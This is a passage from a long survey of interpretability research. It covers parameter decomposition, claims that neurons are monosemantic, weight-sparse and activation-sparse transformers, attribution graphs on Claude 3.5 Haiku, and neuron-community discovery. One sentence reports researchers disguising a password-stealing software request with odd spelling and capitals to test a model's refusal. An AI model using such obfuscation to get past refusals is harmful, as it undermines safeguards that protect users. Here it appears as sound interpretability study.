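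The results on splitting are better. Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. When the researchers enlarged the transcoders' dictionaries from about 4,000 to 32,000 features, the number of features in use grew almost proportionally. When they varied VPD's capacity by a factor of eight, it always used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces. We would expect this if the network had a definite number of real parts, though it doesn't prove that the pieces are those parts. VPD also gave a better balance between accuracy and the number of active units when each method had its usual training objective, but not when all the methods had the same one.

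Transcoders don't cover attention, but VPD divides attention matrices into pieces as it does other weight matrices. The model has a typical previous-token head, the kind that supplies induction heads with information. VPD found one piece in the query matrix and one in the key matrix that together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. Removing the interaction between these pieces destroyed this attention in every head where it had been noticeable, so a researcher who studied only the previous-token head would have missed part of the mechanism.

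Researchers can also edit pieces of the weights. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes a piece that recognises the eyes of emoticons such as ";)". Changing this piece's output to favour the letter "o" led the model to complete emoticons as shocked faces. Fine-tuning did better at the same edit, with similarly small side effects.

Several pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when their input was positive and one when it was negative, so the method hasn't eliminated polysemanticity. In the LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one participant doubted whether the method could separate two circuits that are both active on nearly every token, because it relies on pieces being unnecessary some of the time.

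### The car and the dogs

The case for learned units rested on the belief that individual neurons mix unrelated features. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and Olah had misread the original evidence. In 2019 they had found a circuit in InceptionV1 that connects a car detector to a group of neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. *Zoom In* presented this circuit as an example of superposition. The network seemed to be storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could read it.

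Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads this combination. He attributes the connections to ordinary generalisation and says it was the only such circuit he ever saw. According to a Newsroom America article, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he also thinks that the famous neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape found in both.

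His stronger evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. He and Olah had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata trained the model again with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smallest had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. If networks superpose features for lack of room, the smallest versions should instead have had the most features mixed together in their neurons.

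For language models, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, he and his colleagues estimated that:

- about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots
- about 7% have two related jobs
- about 2–4% remain unexplained.

These figures are far higher than earlier ones. In 2023, OpenAI published automated descriptions of neurons and counted about 1.7% of the neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

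He explains most of the remaining oddities by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect new things during training, each connected to an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things, while its history would show how they are connected. But allowing such connections makes the claim harder to test, because almost any two things are connected by some chain of associations, and a researcher looking for one will often find it.

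Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on how many weak activations researchers include and what they count as one job. Some apparent second jobs came from the measuring tool, which only checked earlier words. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated activations until he noticed that the next word was often "boat".

### How few neurons does a token need?

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. An MLP layer in such a model contains many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the loss by 2.9%.

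Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier components activate each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one clearly dominant mode. This definition suits circuits better than a list of top examples does, because two inputs that look unrelated to a person may have the same effect on the network. But some neurons were polysemantic even by this definition.

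They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, and tested these in three ways. A model given a description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Its token-by-token predictions of strong activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. It could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The first test is fairly easy, because even a vague description such as "about sport" will usually rule out random text. The second is more demanding, but it focuses on strong activations, where descriptions work best.

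Bushnaq's warning about loss also applies to this 2.9% rise. In Goodfire's 67-million-parameter model, a rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.84, or about 5%, was equivalent to losing nearly three quarters of the training compute. The conversion would be different for a larger model, so this example shows only that the percentage alone is a poor guide to what is missing.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of neurons need no more units than circuits made of autoencoder features. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) extends this finding to groups of neurons that work together, though it leaves many prompts unexplained.

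Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied neurons' outputs instead of the inputs that activate them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its output is the same in both cases. They found that a neuron's output contained two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

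### The share falls but the number rises

Goodfire's figure for sparsity came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token if its loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%. In all four families of dense (ordinary) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needs about 20 times as many for each token.

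| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Even the smallest share in Gemma 3 is well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. Part of the difference arises because their figure doesn't count the shared expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is active on every token and which they left untouched. With the shared expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons. If neurons are instead chosen from a single pool of all active neurons, 12% is enough.

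The router may also make an expert's neurons look more selective than they are, because it sorts the tokens before the expert receives them. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router. inneratom-ai hasn't yet tried this on the model that Goodfire tested.

This is compatible with the claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai plan to test separately. But even if every neuron were clear, a network could still need 286,000 of them for one token, and nobody can follow a computation with that many steps without some way to summarise it.

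### Superposition in the stream

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that both sides may be partly right. She expects superposition in the residual stream of a typical, well-trained model, but not among its MLP neurons. She gives four reasons:

1. If there were superposition everywhere, interference would produce too much noise.
2. The stream has much more need for compression.
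3. Correcting the errors would probably cost more than the compression saves.
4. VPD found fewer MLP pieces in use than there are MLP neurons.

The model that VPD decomposed illustrates the second reason. Its residual stream has 768 dimensions, while its four MLP layers have 3,072 neurons each, all of which have to read from and write to that stream. The model also supports the fourth reason, since its 12,288 MLP neurons outnumber the 9,972 pieces that VPD used in the whole network, including the attention layers. But Linsefors is one of VPD's developers, and the count is only as reliable as the decomposition. The true number of mechanisms could be higher if the missing performance in the earlier table comes from mechanisms that VPD failed to find.

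The best-known evidence on the other side has weakened. A toy network had appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons, which would mean the computation itself was in superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the network's advantage to an unintended mixing of its inputs, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing.

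The number of facts a language model can store depends on its number of weights, so the common objection that models know more facts than they have neurons is not decisive. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, give a formula for building an MLP layer that stores F facts in a number of weights proportional to F log F, the best possible rate. Each MLP neuron in VPD's model has 1,536 weights, half for reading from the stream and half for writing to it, so a layer has room for far more facts than its number of neurons suggests.

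This answers the objection, but the facts are then spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so its storage is partly readable, but no single neuron explains how the model recalls it.

Some measurements still count against using neurons as the units. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, combinations of neurons gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which concerns networks trained to have few active neurons, reports that an ordinary model's neurons scored 0.565 on an interpretability test where guessing scores 0.5. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet is old and the ordinary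 transformer was small, but he argues that image models are readable at every size.

MIT Technology Review asked other researchers about Cammarata's essay, and Newsroom America summarised their doubts. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and left the hard problems as hard as they were. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said the field understands less than 0.01% of what happens inside leading models, and that the essay misleads the public about the field's progress. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the outlook for interpretability.

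Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Even when we know a neuron's main job, we still need to explain the weights that make it respond as it does and what thousands of other neurons do with its output. Cammarata concedes that what he reports is not a full solution, and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter.

### What each unit explains and leaves out

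| Unit | Explains well | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | An actual part of the network, with known weights and a fixed direction that it writes to the stream | Attention, and computations that depend on many neurons together |
| Autoencoder feature | What a layer represents, including in the residual stream | The reconstruction error, and how the weights compute the feature |
| Piece of the weights | How a matrix computes something, including across attention heads | Much of the performance when other pieces are missing, and circuits that are always active |

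*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons, which need no extra training, on two practical tasks. Neurons generally beat keyword searches at detecting harmful text but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When used as steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained steering vectors.

Neurons can't replace learned features everywhere, because the residual stream has no neurons and nothing else in it singles out one set of axes. Even if Cammarata is right about MLP layers, researchers still need probes, autoencoders or something similar to find out what the stream holds at a given point.

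The narrow stream also causes problems for every choice of unit. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that even perfectly clear units have to write to and read from it, so their directions overlap. In the earlier example with three features in two dimensions, a component that writes feature a and another that reads feature b have a virtual weight of −0.5 between them, although the network may never use this connection. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Even a large weight between two well-understood units may therefore play no part in what the network does, and researchers have to look at the data to find out which connections it uses.

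## Networks trained to be easier to take apart

Researchers can train a network to have few connections instead of working out which of its many connections matter. In a short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao of OpenAI recommends forcing most weights to zero. He calls this a straightforward way to get rid of interference weights, the connections that exist only because directions overlap. But such models are very expensive to train.

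### Keeping most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models of this kind on Python code, using an architecture close to GPT-2's. After every training step, they kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix held 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and −0.7, and half of its weights could stay, 0.9 and −0.7 would remain. The next step updated all the weights, including those at zero, so a zeroed weight could return if its update was large enough.

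The researchers start training with every weight available and gradually lower the number that can be nonzero, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. They also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at several points in the network. A table of which token tends to follow which stays dense, because its meaning is obvious and the rest of the model then doesn't have to learn these pairs.

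Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which the researchers call channels. Spreading one concept over many channels would use up scarce connections, so training discourages it.

### Cutting out the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the model has to follow a variable name with ".add" if the variable holds a set and with "+=" if it holds a string.

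To find the circuit for a task, they attach an on–off switch to every node. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the stream. Switching a node off freezes it at its average over the training data. A second round of training leaves the weights alone and adjusts only the switches, to minimise

task loss + c × number of nodes left on

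where c is the penalty for each node. The researchers then take the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, which means that the right answer typically gets a probability of about 86%. Their averages come from all kinds of code, so they remove more information than the averages over similar sentences that Wang and colleagues used for the indirect-object circuit.

Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model with the same training loss. Deleting a circuit's nodes from the full sparse model badly damaged the model's performance on the circuit's task. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights lowered its loss and made its circuits smaller.

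The factor of 16 may partly reflect that a sparse model has fewer connections everywhere. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights of a trained image classifier and then retrained it. Its circuits had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, respectively, but slightly more nodes than before. In a replication with small language models, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) counted nodes and found smaller circuits in all three sparse models on two tasks, and in two of the three on another. The advantage can therefore extend to nodes as well as connections, but it varies with the task.

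### Closing a quotation mark

In the quotation-mark task, the model sees an opening bracket and quotation mark as one token, `("` or `('`, and has to predict the matching `")` or `')` at the end of the string. Gao and colleagues followed the whole computation:

1. The embedding writes the opening token to a few channels of the residual stream.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels. Neuron 985 is positive for both kinds of opening token, so it detects quotation marks. Neuron 460 is positive for `("` and negative for `('`, so it tells them apart.
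3. Head 82 in layer 10 uses the output of neuron 985 as its key. The query at the end of the string is always positive, so the head attends to the opening token.
4. The head copies the output of neuron 460 from there to the end of the string. A positive value raises the logit of `")`, and a negative value raises the logit of `')`.

The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a researcher could plausibly find the circuit by reading the weights, without first choosing a task. Treating the query as constant is only an approximation. Fixing it at a constant on all kinds of code caused 18% of the loss increase that removing it caused, so the query does vary somewhat on other text.

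In another task, the model has to close a list with `]` or, if the list is nested, with `]]`. One head attends almost equally to all earlier tokens, so it measures nesting depth roughly as

number of opening brackets / number of tokens so far

A later head acts only if this value is high enough. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, but in 50 tokens they give only 0.04. The explanation therefore predicts that the model will fail to close long nested lists correctly, and the model does fail this way. Dense models of similar ability fail in the same way. This is some evidence that they count brackets similarly, although long lists could also be difficult for other reasons.

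The researchers explained each of the three circuits with about a day's work, whereas Cammarata and colleagues spent months on curve detectors. But they chose circuits that looked simple. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers had to remove some redundant parts by hand. Gao concedes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that randomly chosen neurons are generally much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

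### Circuits that the model may not use

Drori agreed that the circuits look interpretable but doubted that they show what the model does, because a search over thousands of switches might put together a circuit that solves the task in a way the model doesn't. To test this, Drori made up a task in which a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods," should continue with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. No model would learn this from ordinary text, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, with "she" and "he", needed about 10 nodes.

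Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could predict the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it couldn't have been relying on the second name. Many of the pruned circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched. Some nodes also had a different meaning in the pruned model than in the original.

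Layer normalisation, which can also hide the effect of an ablation, makes the problem worse by amplifying the nodes that remain. When Drori held the scaling at its original value, the circuits became much larger.

Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training itself. Drori's experiments set discarded nodes to zero instead of to their averages, which made the circuits smaller but perhaps less faithful, so the results don't carry over directly to OpenAI's circuits. Still, Gao and colleagues admit that their own circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test in which researchers swap activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. A commenter on Drori's post suggests letting an optimiser choose which discarded nodes to switch back on, much as VPD does with pieces of the weights.

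### The cost

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the hardware for this does about 16 times as much arithmetic per second as the rest of the chip, but it is of little use for weights scattered among zeros. Training also calculates an update for every weight, including those it then resets to zero.

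For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. A wider model can make up for this, but Gao and colleagues couldn't keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a survey, still describes this as a challenge. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They hope instead to build sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3 and look in them for motifs that also occur in larger dense models.

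### Bridges to a dense model

To connect a sparse model with an existing dense one, Gao and colleagues trained the sparse model together with a set of bridges. A bridge before each attention layer and each MLP layer translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training penalises poor translations, as well as changed predictions when a run starts in one model, passes through a bridge and finishes in the other.

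The researchers then changed a single channel in the sparse model and transferred the change to the dense model. They gave the dense model code with a double quotation mark, but changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type as if the mark were single. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change to a channel that distinguishes "while True" from "return True" made the dense model more likely to write a colon, though the effect was weaker.

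These are two hand-picked channels in a four-layer model, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. The results show that a channel in the sparse model corresponds to a direction the dense model uses, but not that the dense model computes this direction in the same way. A researcher would need evidence of that to transfer the explanation of a circuit to the dense model.

Other researchers start from the dense model itself. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix W by a product of two sparse matrices, A and B:

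W ≈ AB

Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The method replaced single matrices in models with up to 27 billion parameters, and all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. At the same accuracy, its circuits usually had fewer connections than those of transcoders or VPD. The method takes far less compute than training a sparse model, but a unit with few connections doesn't necessarily have a clear meaning.

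In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned existing models to pass information between as few token positions as possible. OLMo-7B kept 0.44% of its attention connections, while its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits in the fine-tuned models had up to 100 times fewer connections between components. But fine-tuning may change how a model does a task, so a simple circuit found afterwards may not be the one the original model used.

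### Short programs for single weights

If sparse training separates a network's functions, even a single weight might have a clear purpose. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this on MLP weights. They set one weight at a time to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short Python programs that return true where the weight matters. For example, one weight in OpenAI's sparse model matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

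To score a program, they remove the weight everywhere except where the program returns true:

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_∅ − L₀)

Here L₀ is the model's original loss, L_∅ the loss without the weight, and L_f the loss with the weight restored only where the program returns true. They also calculate an inverse by restoring the weight only where the program returns false. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 10 millionths. Restoring it only where the program returns true leaves a rise of 1 millionth, so the recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only where the program returns false leaves a rise of 8 millionths, so the inverse is 0.2 and the score is 0.8, just above the pass mark of 0.75. The program also has to return false for at least half of all tokens, since a program that always returned true would have perfect recovery.

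The strictest version of the test repeats the scoring on ten new samples of text and counts only weights that pass reliably.

| Model | Pass on the original text | Pass on one new sample | Pass reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

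These percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero. The gap between sparse and dense models is large, and it persisted when the researchers used other language models to write the programs. But even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights fail. The share that pass rises to about a quarter among the weights with the largest effects. Dense models have very few such weights, so part of the gap may arise because a single weight matters less in a dense model and its effect is harder to measure.

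The programs mostly check the current token or its neighbours. None tracks longer-range context, such as whether a string is still open, so the method would miss weights that depend on it. A program also describes only when a weight matters, so researchers would still have to work out what the weight contributes.

### Eight active neurons out of 8,192

Another way to simplify a network is to keep all its weights but let only a few neurons activate at a time. *Sparse Transformer*, by Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, does this in five-layer models trained on children's stories. Each MLP layer computes

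MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

where V_in and V_out are the layer's input and output weights, and TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the others to zero. The output is therefore a sum of at most K known vectors, one for each active neuron.

The researchers trained 35 models with different values of K and different widths M, where M is the number of neurons in a layer divided by the 256 dimensions of the residual stream. The loss roughly followed

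loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Cutting K from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, or about 1.03. The layer has to be about 2.3 times as wide to cancel this increase. If the formula holds for larger models, this is a modest overhead compared with that of sparse weights.

The researchers measured interpretability by having a language model describe a neuron and then use the description to pick out texts that activate it. The main sparse model, with 8 active neurons out of 8,192 in each layer, scored 0.866, where guessing scores 0.5. A dense model with the same loss but an eighth as many neurons scored 0.605. A dense model as wide as the sparse one scored 0.667, so width alone doesn't explain the improvement. The researchers scored only one of their sparse models, so it's unclear how quickly interpretability falls as more neurons become active.

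The circuits are small too. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Keeping only 11 MLP neurons preserved 95% of this probability, and removing those 11 left about 20% of it. For 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to preserve 95% of the probability. These circuits leave out attention. A search chose their neurons by how well they reproduced the answer, so Drori's doubts about pruning also apply here.

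### Known answers for testing methods

The main objection to all this work is that a model built to be easy to interpret may reveal little about the models people use. Sparse training makes it harder for a model to spread a computation over many neurons, which may be what dense models do. Gao and colleagues found that their sparse and dense models have trouble with largely the same tokens, but models can make similar mistakes for different reasons.

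The usual reply is that such models give researchers known answers against which to test interpretability methods. In a dense language model, nobody can check whether a sparse autoencoder has found the right features. In the sparse-activation model, researchers know exactly which vectors the neurons add to the residual stream. Korznikov and colleagues trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer and compared the directions each tool found with the real ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the transcoder averaged 0.709 and the autoencoder 0.465. The transcoder also scored higher in all the variants they tried.

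They also used the model to study superposition. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate a sparse layer of 8,192, and each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse ones. One mixed body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. This shows that compression can mix clear units together, but the researchers forced the compression, so it doesn't show whether ordinary training produces the same mixtures.

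Researchers also know the answers only in a limited sense. They know the layer's vectors, but nobody has written down the algorithm that the whole model runs, as programmers can for a transformer compiled from code. A method that does well on a sparse model might still fail on a dense one, so failures on sparse models are more informative than successes. The autoencoder had as many features as the layer had neurons, and the layer's output was a sum of a few fixed vectors, as the method assumes. If an autoencoder recovers those vectors so poorly even in these conditions, researchers have little reason to trust that the features it finds in a dense model are that model's real units.

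## From circuits to accounts of larger parts of a model

The 26 attention heads behind the indirect-object task explain one behaviour of GPT-2 Small on one kind of sentence. To explain more of a model, researchers have tried tracing everything that leads to a single prediction, and searching millions of predictions for neurons that repeatedly work together.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a map of the steps behind one prediction. Its nodes are mostly learned features, and its connections show how much each feature contributes to later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one as follows:

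1. Train a replacement for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the output of that MLP layer and all later ones.
2. Run the model on a prompt and add error nodes, which hold the difference between the real MLP outputs and the reproduced ones. With these included, the output is exactly the same as the model's.
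3. Fix the attention patterns and the scaling factors of layer normalisation at the values they have on this prompt.
4. Calculate how much each active node contributes to each later one.
5. Remove the nodes and connections that hardly affect the prediction, and group features with related meanings by hand.

Fixing attention and scaling means that the contributions simply add up. Feature s contributes

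a_s × w_st

to the input of feature t, where a_s is the activation of s and w_st is the combined weight of all direct paths from s to t on this prompt. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 3 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, it contributes 1.5.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The error nodes show how much the features miss, but researchers can't interpret them or trace them further back.

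### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a transcoder with 30 million features. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

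The graph has a path for each possibility. On the longer path, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the name of a capital. The "Texas" features and the capital-promoting features together activate "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of "Austin". The shorter path consists of direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypass the "Texas" features.

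A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested whether the graph also held for Claude 3.5 Haiku by changing that model's activations. When they inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

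They also replaced the state. They identified the features for California from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They then inhibited "Texas" and activated "California" on the Dallas prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". Some replacements that weren't US states also worked, but the researchers had to activate those features more strongly.

These tests are good evidence that the model represents Texas as an intermediate step and uses it, but they don't show how much of the answer depends on that step and how much on the shortcut. They are also fairly coarse. The researchers changed whole groups of features at once and set inhibited features to negative values, which the features never have in normal use. Ameisen and colleagues explain that they typically tried the change at several layers and used the layer where it had the largest effect.

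### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are among these successes. They warn that even these examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The most serious omission is how attention patterns form. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Attending to the right earlier word is central to what an induction head does, and researchers could already explain how this happens in a two-layer model in 2021. Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. Asked when the Second World War ended, the model picks option B, 1945. The graph traces this answer to the letter B in the prompt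 but omits how the model recognises 1945 as correct.

Researchers have since developed methods to fill this gap. In July 2025, Anthropic published a method for explaining attention patterns by interactions between features and adding these interactions to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses a single run of the model, without a replacement model, to trace why each head attends where it does. However, explaining attention makes the graphs more complicated. An attention score depends on pairs of features, one at each of two positions, so the number of possible contributions grows with the square of the number of features.

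Some graphs consist mostly of error nodes. In one test, researchers used odd spelling and capitals to disguise a request for software that steals passwords. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

The graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature can matter because something has switched it off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for being unable to answer a question are active by default, and features for familiar people suppress them. The researchers found this only by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin".

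Finally, the replacement model may reach the same result as the original model in a different way. On a prompt about capital cities, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer shows "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version compresses the repeated "Copenhagen" features into the first layer, so its graph doesn't show this exchange. If the original model does work through the longer chain, the cross-layer graph is easier to read but wrong about how the model reaches its answer.

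### Interference in the weights

A graph for one prompt does not describe the whole model, because attention patterns, errors and active features all change with the prompt. Graphs are also hard to combine, because the same step may involve different features in each one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve, which is a case of feature splitting.

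A general account would have to come from the weights, which are the same for every prompt. But many of the virtual weights between features are interference, caused by overlapping directions in the residual stream. Researchers listed the strongest weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, and many of the connected features had no clear link to games. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) think that such weights may be the main obstacle to explaining models globally. They add that Anthropic's team studied single prompts largely to avoid this problem.

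Turner and colleagues measured the problem in a language model with one layer and 2.9 million weights. They rewrote the model as connections between tokens, positions, features and logits, which gave 331 million virtual weights. For example, the model has to complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The last token is "IN", and the largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions". In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight can only make the predictions worse. It does little harm because other weights usually override it.

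They then scored each weight by its effectiveness, which is how much the model's predictions change without it, and its helpfulness, which is how much worse the predictions get without it. Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness removed "utions" from the top of the list and put "E" in second place, behind "T". Across the whole model, removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats.

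That still leaves about 100 million weights. Nearly half of the virtual weights in a random sample were helpful on average, so even a perfect filter would leave tens of millions to explain in a tiny model. Turner and colleagues suspect that the units are wrong and that better ones would need far fewer connections, but nobody has found such units yet.

The measurements become impractical in larger models. The 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku form hundreds of trillions of pairs, too many to test one by one. A filter that favours connections between features that are often active together needs less computation, but it handles inhibition badly, because two features are rarely active together when one reliably suppresses the other.

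### Groups of neurons across ten million prompts

In November 2026, Goodfire published *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, a search for groups of MLP neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses together. The researchers chose no behaviours in advance. Their method has four steps:

1. For each of ten million prompts, estimate how much every neuron affects the predicted next token. The estimate is the neuron's activation multiplied by the gradient of the token's log probability, ignoring the sign. Keep the top five neurons in each layer.
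2. Link two neurons if they appear in these lists together much more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
3. Use a clustering algorithm to divide the linked neurons into groups of up to 128. Repeat this at six settings, from coarse to fine.
4. Test the groups on new prompts. Removing a group must change the prediction substantially. Keeping the group while removing the other neurons in the same layers must preserve it.

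A few neurons matter on so many prompts that the researchers treat them as "always on" and keep them in the second test. They also check that clearing the layers without keeping the group does damage, because otherwise the second test would be too easy to pass.

One group has six neurons spread over six layers. It does not predict the word "an". It acts after "an", where it promotes words that begin with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the model's top prediction is "essential", but without the six neurons it is "crucial". The researchers tested the group on 8,000 prompts ending in "an":

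| Neurons removed from the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in probability of the top word |
|---|---|---|
| The six | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except four "always on" neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
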